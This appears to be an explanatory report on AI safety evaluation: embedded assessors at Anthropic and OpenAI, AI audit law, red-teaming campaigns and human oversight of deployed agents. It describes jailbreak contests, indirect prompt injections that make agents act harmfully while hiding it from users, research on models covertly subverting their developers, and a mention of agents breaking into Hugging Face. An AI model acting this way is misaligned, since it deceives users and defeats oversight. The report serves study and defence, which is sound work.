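In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. They would also attack the models and test the safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal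 is not exclusive. Anthropic planned to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture planned to work for other developers.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said it did so because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to or answer to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

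Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership the two companies had announced in December 2025. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could frighten off some of its own customers. But a consulting company of its size doesn't depend on a single client for survival, and it can supply far more people than the nonprofits can. Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. That is a good reason to have Accenture test products, but it has less to do with whether Accenture would publish something Anthropic didn't like.

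METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic too, uses its own money and takes none from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. METR was not paid for assessing whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary of that assessment, which METR disclosed, and METR approved the final text.

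### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

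In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details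 from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They added that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private, according to the full statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI also agreed with the researchers that the industry needs to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and repeated its commitment to outside assessors.

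Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI has not said what the researchers did, perhaps for privacy reasons, so there is nothing to check. The researchers' account is more specific, but it is one side's account, and they may not have seen the evidence against them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. This probably reflects OpenAI's reputation more than any knowledge of what happened. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an auditor could break a confidentiality rule while doing it.

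The damage to an auditor is much the same whichever side is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who has seen the main contact with METR leave will hesitate to volunteer information to the next evaluator. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't cut METR off, and in November METR was one of the four organisations it chose.

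### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how AI models behave. Each assessor has a different task and different terms, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements.

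| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; conversations with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to monitor and debug them | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
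| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a contract under which OpenAI pays for computing power, equipment and a place to work but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those approved can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, and read the models' unedited written reasoning, safety documents, selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier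 training and testing. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction may matter more than the redactions, because if the internal-only models behave worse than the released ones, the public report will describe only the better-behaved models. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives haven't resolved. The committee has some authority over the company, but it belongs to the same organisation.

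Apollo negotiated a different limit on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this right to describe the conditions and limits of the work is an essential part of the agreement.

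Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found, or it could ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

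The rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened, but it works badly for information that leaves no log. If a manager decided in a corridor conversation to ignore a warning, the only evidence may be what two people remember. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had talked, which employees might well worry about after October.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published what it wanted from outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense if a report would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. But delaying a conclusion about how the company manages risk mostly gives the company time to prepare a response.

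The relationships between OpenAI and its assessors differ too. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods designed to prevent scheming, which gives it valuable experience but also some stake in how OpenAI's work in this area looks. Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the company down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because an assessor who helps to debug a training run is partly assessing its own work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an audit.

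### Is this employee-level access?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and many safety researchers said that the November agreements fell far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. At Apollo, an evaluator approached by an unapproved OpenAI employee must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx asked people to imagine an "employee" who could discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list. None of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI employees use to message each other.

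Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and gave METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

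OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows it to withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible.

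The critics are right about the promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's announcement presents the programme as meeting the company's commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is allowing assessments by credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

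How much the missing access matters depends on the question. Transluce can judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good mostly from the tests, the transcripts and the models, so Slack would probably add little. Apollo has to find out whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. For that question, having only approved conversations and no Slack is a serious handicap, because an employee's message about something odd an agent did could be exactly the evidence Apollo needs, and staff might have discussed the episode without anyone entering it in a monitoring log.

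### The White House Accord and the law

The companies can change all of these arrangements, because none is legally required. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented to technology leaders on 29 September, didn't change that. It encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would face embarrassment but no penalty.

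In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The idea of independent verification organisations comes largely from Fathom, a policy nonprofit. In Fathom's model, the government licenses private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

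Licensing and registration can keep out incompetent auditors and let the state remove dishonest ones, but they don't by themselves stop a company from picking the most accommodating approved auditor. To copy Gujarat, California would also have to stop companies from choosing their auditors and pay someone to repeat a sample of the work. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring independent verification organisations into federal law.

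The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. The code requires developers to obtain an independent assessment in specified situations. The version published in 2025 waives this requirement if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

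Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan is more worried that companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

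New York City's Local Law 144 already forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The tool doesn't have to pass. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) found few published audits on employers' websites. The study couldn't determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that had posted nothing might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool wasn't covered. New York's State Comptroller later criticised the city's enforcement, which relied heavily on complaints. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that an algorithm scored them.

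## How adversarial testers search for failures

An adversarial tester starts with a harm and looks for a way to cause it, whether or not the vendor has promised anything, whereas an auditor starts with a claim. At the hospital, the harm might be a stranger obtaining a patient's record through the booking agent. Before anyone attacks the agent, somebody has to decide which strangers to worry about, which testers should play them and what the testers may do.

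### Choosing the harm and the attacker

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. One for the hospital might describe a stranger who can send referral letters but has no login. Another might describe a receptionist who wants to read a neighbour's notes. The receptionist already has a login, so tests with hostile letters would reveal little about that risk.

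*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses the risk that a novice might use Claude to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A novice would need detailed answers to most of the many questions involved, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A single answer would therefore help much less than a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works reliably on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten forbidden questions and reserved the top reward for a method that got detailed answers to all ten.

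*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in late 2025 in which the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent reads during its work, such as an email. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it, because users tend to see only that reply.

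Other campaigns leave the threat model broad in the hope of finding more kinds of fault, but this can backfire. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early campaigns and found that some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

### Recruiting the testers

To look for failures, a developer can use its own staff, invite experts, open a contest to the public or offer a standing reward for particular faults. Each method tends to reveal different problems.

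In 2022 Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to make its early chatbots say harmful things. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that they made 38,961 attacks. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. Anthropic paid most of the crowdworkers per set of five conversations, and some crowdworkers reused one template with a word or two changed. Staff know the system and can take their time, but they may share its designers' assumptions.

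Experts can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work, whereas Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their crowdworkers could judge answers about weapons or drugs. In the campaigns Feffer and colleagues reviewed, experts usually had looser limits on time and computing power, sometimes worked with models stripped of safeguards, and explored risks in more detail. Governments can supply experts too. A team from CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing centre, combined experts in cybersecurity and in AI agents to look for new security holes in OpenAI's agents.

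Open contests bring in a wider range of people. The hacker conference DEF CON held one in 2023 that was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Feffer and colleagues warn that time limits at events like this push people toward easy targets and may leave harder ones untested. A longer contest can compare many models. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models, ran a month-long contest sponsored by UK AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially if the first model was hard to break. A company testing only its own product would have learned little about this pattern.

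A bounty is a standing reward for reported faults, and it encourages testers to search deeply for the faults its rules cover. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts answers to its harmful biological questions. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional security flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Bounty rules also exclude some faults. OpenAI has a separate bounty for safety faults, under which a method of hijacking an agent must work at least half the time to qualify, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This saves reviewers from investigating flukes. But an attack that works one time in ten would earn nothing, even though an attacker who tried it ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least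 once.

| Campaign | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 attacks | Testers rated about 35% of their own attacks successful |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty, reported in 2025 | 183 active, of 405 invited | More than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 who passed at least one level | About 3,700 hours | Four cleared all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
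| Gray Swan and UK AISI, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | More than 62,000 successes; every model failed repeatedly |
| Gray Swan's follow-up, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successes; every model failed |

In Anthropic's two campaigns in 2025, the public found a universal jailbreak within a week, while invited testers found none in two months. These results aren't a fair comparison of an open crowd with a selected group. Both groups attacked classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones, but the invited testers faced a prototype so cautious that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The public also had different questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account with the same title, points out that an automated grader gave the public quicker feedback than a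 real attacker would get.

Finding enough testers is becoming harder. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, testers usually got past the defenses of even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have become more robust since then, and attacking an agent takes more technical preparation. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But he thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could still become competent without years of experience.

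### Rules, permission and the strain of the work

Testers often get advantages that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic described the design of its safeguards to the bounty testers and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed before they tried again. Dziemian and colleagues showed contestants the agent's conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover all of this, and might take months to find faults that testers can find in a short campaign. The results are therefore a poor guide to how soon a real attack would succeed.

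In the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave the models made-up names that differed between contestants, so that reputations wouldn't steer people toward particular models. Attacks take place in sandboxes, which Gray Swan and third parties also test for ways out. Under the current rules, a human must direct every agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving.

An outsider who attacks a live system without permission may break its terms of use or a computer-crime law. Since 2022, the U.S. Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account. It also concerns security flaws, so someone looking for biased or dangerous answers can't be sure it applies.

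A bounty gives testers clearer permission, within limits. Help Net Security notes that people who test the connections between OpenAI's agents and outside services must also obey those services' terms. The hospital's vendor, likewise, can authorise attacks on its own agent but not on the pharmacy's computers. In Gray Swan's private contests, which sometimes use models without safeguards, testers sign nondisclosure agreements. The agreements keep dangerous details from spreading but could also stop a tester from warning the public about a fault that nobody repairs.

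The work can be unpleasant, because testers may spend their days prompting and reading descriptions of violence or abuse. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who had to read attacks they hadn't written, could preview a conversation and skip it. They also had a group chat with the researchers and an optional well-being survey after ten tasks. They generally reported few negative emotions, and some called the work fun. But people who found it upsetting could have quit or ignored the survey, and reviewing a few batches of conversations is much less exposure than a full-time job.

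### Why directed search finds more

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary referral letters makes the hospital's agent send a record to the wrong person, while 1 in 50 letters written to cause this error succeeds. By the formula that auditors use for clean runs, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary letters, or about 150 hostile ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A hospital that receives 2,000 referrals a week would take 15 weeks to receive that many ordinary letters, while a tester could write the 150 hostile ones in a few days.

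The calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success, but testers differ. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. Suppose that one tester in ten succeeds on a fifth of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate is still 1 in 50. But if the hospital hires one tester at random for all 150 attempts, its chance of finding the fault is only about 10%, the chance of picking a tester who can succeed. Ten testers making 15 attempts each would raise it to about 64%, and 150 testers making one attempt each would bring it back to 95%. This is a good reason to recruit varied testers, even if some look less qualified.

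A campaign can also end long before testers have found all the faults. In the late 2025 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of slowing by the end. A longer contest would probably have produced more successes, though many might have been variations on attacks that contestants had already found.

### Deciding what counts as a success

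A program can detect some failures by checking the agent's log for a forbidden action, such as opening another patient's record. Dziemian and colleagues used such a check in 39 of their 41 scenarios, usually with an AI judge to decide whether the agent's reply hid what it had done. In the spring 2025 contest, an automated system judged first, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes.

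Harmful text is harder to grade. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how successful 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attacks were. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement rose to 0.49.

Automated graders can disagree as much as people do. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two models. Depending on the grader, a model's attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The graders also disagreed about which model was easier to break, while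 a human reader found little difference. One grader marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. The human reader was a single researcher who could also be wrong, but the check showed that at least some of the differences came from the graders.

Paying testers gives them a reason to exploit the grading. In Anthropic's bounty, an AI grader compared each answer with a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer earned money if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from that model. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited this system, partly by writing prompts that produced very long answers, which picked up more points. Many of these answers were probably much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores would indicate. Testers also had little reason to aim for more than half the typical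 score, so the campaign may have missed stronger attacks.

### Repairing and testing again

A successful attack doesn't always show what needs repair. In one report from Anthropic's bounty that initially looked like a universal jailbreak, the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the surrounding software let a little more text through afterwards. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this.

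Anthropic later repaired and retested the classifiers over several rounds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers attack the older design, which checked questions and answers separately, and then built one that reads each answer together with its question. They counted an attack as a high-risk fault if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 such faults in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, but with so few faults this is weak evidence that the new design is harder to break. If the two designs were equally easy to break, two or fewer of the 15 faults would be in the new one about a quarter of the time.

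A cheaper version followed, and no single attack in the bounty got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. How convincing a clean retest is therefore depends on who carried it out. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

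The researchers also checked how each repair affected ordinary users. The classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 as practical to deploy had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its greater resistance to attack didn't come simply from refusing more.

### What a success rate leaves out

In the late 2025 contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants were trying to cause failures and had knowledge that real attackers rarely have, so these rates don't show how often users run into a failure. Dziemian and colleagues say that their results don't represent the frequency of attacks in the real world.

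The hospital could estimate its own risk by treating ordinary and hostile letters separately. With the earlier failure rates and 2,000 letters a week, it would expect 0.2 failures a week, or one every five weeks, if no letters were hostile. Two hostile letters a week would raise this only to 0.24, but 100 would raise it to about 2.2. Only the number of hostile letters changes across these cases, and the testers can't supply that number because it depends on who wants the records.

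A system can also be unsafe even if attacks on it rarely succeed, because many attackers need only one success. If one in 200 attempts succeeds, an attacker needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone who starts with a proven attack needs far fewer. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest collected successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. Nearly all the models broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

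The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. In the late 2025 contest, people could try an attack several times before submitting it for judgment. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about which system is safer compare rates that measure different things. A rate is most useful for comparing two versions of one system, when the same kinds of tester attack both under the same rules and the same grader judges the results.

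### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming verges on "security theater" when companies and officials offer it as the answer to every worry about AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times without settling who should do it, which risks it could address or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming campaigns, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Because there is no agreed standard for reports, a company can truthfully say it red-teamed a model after a weekend of casual attempts, even if it fixed none of the faults.

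This criticism applies to vague campaigns, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. They propose questions for an organiser to answer, including which version the testers attacked, what level of risk is acceptable, who is in charge of repairs and how to tell whether the repairs worked. Anthropic answered many of these in its classifier campaigns. It defined the threat, published the scope, announced the public's successful attack within days and tested later versions. But Anthropic also chose the threat, the questions, the grader and the rewards, so the results depend heavily on those choices.

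Repeated outside contests reduce that dependence a little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds, held from late 2025 to August 2026, of Gray Swan's contest for attacks hidden in material that agents read. Another round, with $300,000 in prizes, began in October. New rounds can show whether a developer has done more than block the attacks from earlier rounds. But developers still help pay for the contests, and winning a prize doesn't give a contestant the power to make developers fix what the contest reveals.

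The hospital could create that duty in its contract by requiring the vendor to repair serious faults or switch off the affected function by a fixed date, and then to pay a different tester to try again. The hospital would have to be careful about what it published, because a vendor that expects every embarrassing transcript to become public will probably choose gentler testers. Feffer and colleagues also cite an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they find. The hospital could publish the scope of the testing, the number of serious faults and the date of each repair, but keep the attacks private.

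## How people supervise a running system

After the testers leave, the hospital's agent goes into daily use, and the nurse who approves its cancellations has to catch whatever the testers missed. To stop the agent from wrongly cancelling a scan, she must notice that something looks odd, understand what is wrong, decide to refuse, and act before the agent tells the patient not to come. If she fails at any of these steps, the patient can miss the scan.

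### Notice, understand, decide, act

Suppose the nurse succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time, provided she has completed the earlier ones. She then stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the wrong cancellations. If she notices only 20% of them and the other steps stay at 90%, she stops 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 15%. Perfecting the other three steps would raise that 15% only to 20%, while getting her to notice 60% of the wrong cancellations would raise it to 44%. So a hospital that installs a better stop button after an accident may be improving the wrong step.

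A supervisor can miss a wrong cancellation because it looks just like the other 299 on her screen that day. Warnings help, but she will soon stop reading them if every third entry has one. She can also notice a change without understanding its cause. When the agent began moving appointments to the wrong days, a nurse who queried one could easily have concluded that the patient had asked for the change.

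The reviewer's decision is hard when the agent is usually right, the doctor is in surgery and every refusal needs a written explanation. The reviewer can also refuse too often. If three of the day's 300 cancellations are wrong and she refuses 2% of the 297 correct ones, she keeps about six unnecessary appointments and at most three necessary ones. That may be worthwhile for scans but not for routine check-ups.

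Finally, a supervisor may act too late. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has to intervene before such actions happen, because reviewing the log afterwards can't undo them.

### The conditions for effective oversight

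An overseer can do everything her job description requires and still be unable to stop harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The overseer first needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if everyone ignores her objections. Second, she needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. Third, she needs enough self-control to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving reasonable weight to other people's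 interests.

How much of each a supervisor needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. An admissions officer using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues accept that words such as "sufficient" leave their definition vague, and they don't specify how much effectiveness is enough.

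### A reviewer with thirty seconds

Now suppose the hospital gives the nurse 30 seconds for each cancellation. Her 300 cases take two and a half hours.

She has causal power as long as her refusal reaches the booking system in time. She would lose it if the agent treated silence as consent and went ahead when the 30 seconds ran out. The time limit restricts her epistemic access more. If it takes two minutes to read the notes and find out why a doctor ordered two scans, she will usually have to rely on the agent's summary, which calls one of them a duplicate. Seeing that word first can also bias her through what Sterz and colleagues describe as anchoring, in which people selectively notice information that agrees with the first answer they see.

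Her self-control probably weakens over the two and a half hours. Her intentions depend partly on the hospital. If her manager judges her by how quickly she clears the list, she has a reason to approve. Having to explain each refusal could make her more careful, or it could make her avoid refusals she would struggle to justify.

The nurse could instead use the same two and a half hours to read 75 cases properly. If she picks them at random and three of the 300 are wrong, she can expect to see an average of 0.75 errors. She would do better if a simple rule picked out the cancellations where two doctors had ordered the scans for different reasons. If that rule selected 60 cases containing two of the three errors, she could read them all in two hours and catch both. The third error would go through unread, so somebody would still need to sample the cases the rule left out.

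In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Some preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which could leave the worst errors undetected in the difficult ones. The researchers studied how participants experienced the task, so the results are better evidence about motivation than about how many wrong grades each approach would catch.

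### Bainbridge's ironies

The nurse's difficulties are much older than AI agents. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described them in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that when designers consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them, the designers' own errors become a major source of operating problems. The designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support for doing them.

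After a system is automated, its operator usually still has two kinds of task. She monitors the system, and when it fails she either takes over or calls someone more experienced.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that automation gives her little chance to practise. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. She also needs more skill than usual, because the process is probably already behaving abnormally when she takes over. Researchers have since measured this loss of skill in other occupations, including medicine.

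The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is a general understanding of how the process behaves, which people develop by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have the same understanding. The second is a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators who controlled plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

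Bainbridge cites experiments on monitoring from around 1950 by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. These and later studies showed that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch for rare events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

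Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task when a company has installed a computer because it decides better and faster than people. The operator can't check in real time that each decision is right. She can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the same judgment that the company thought inadequate for making them.

According to Bainbridge, a system should shut itself down if doing so is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can practise on simulators or control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to control. No one can rehearse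 an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

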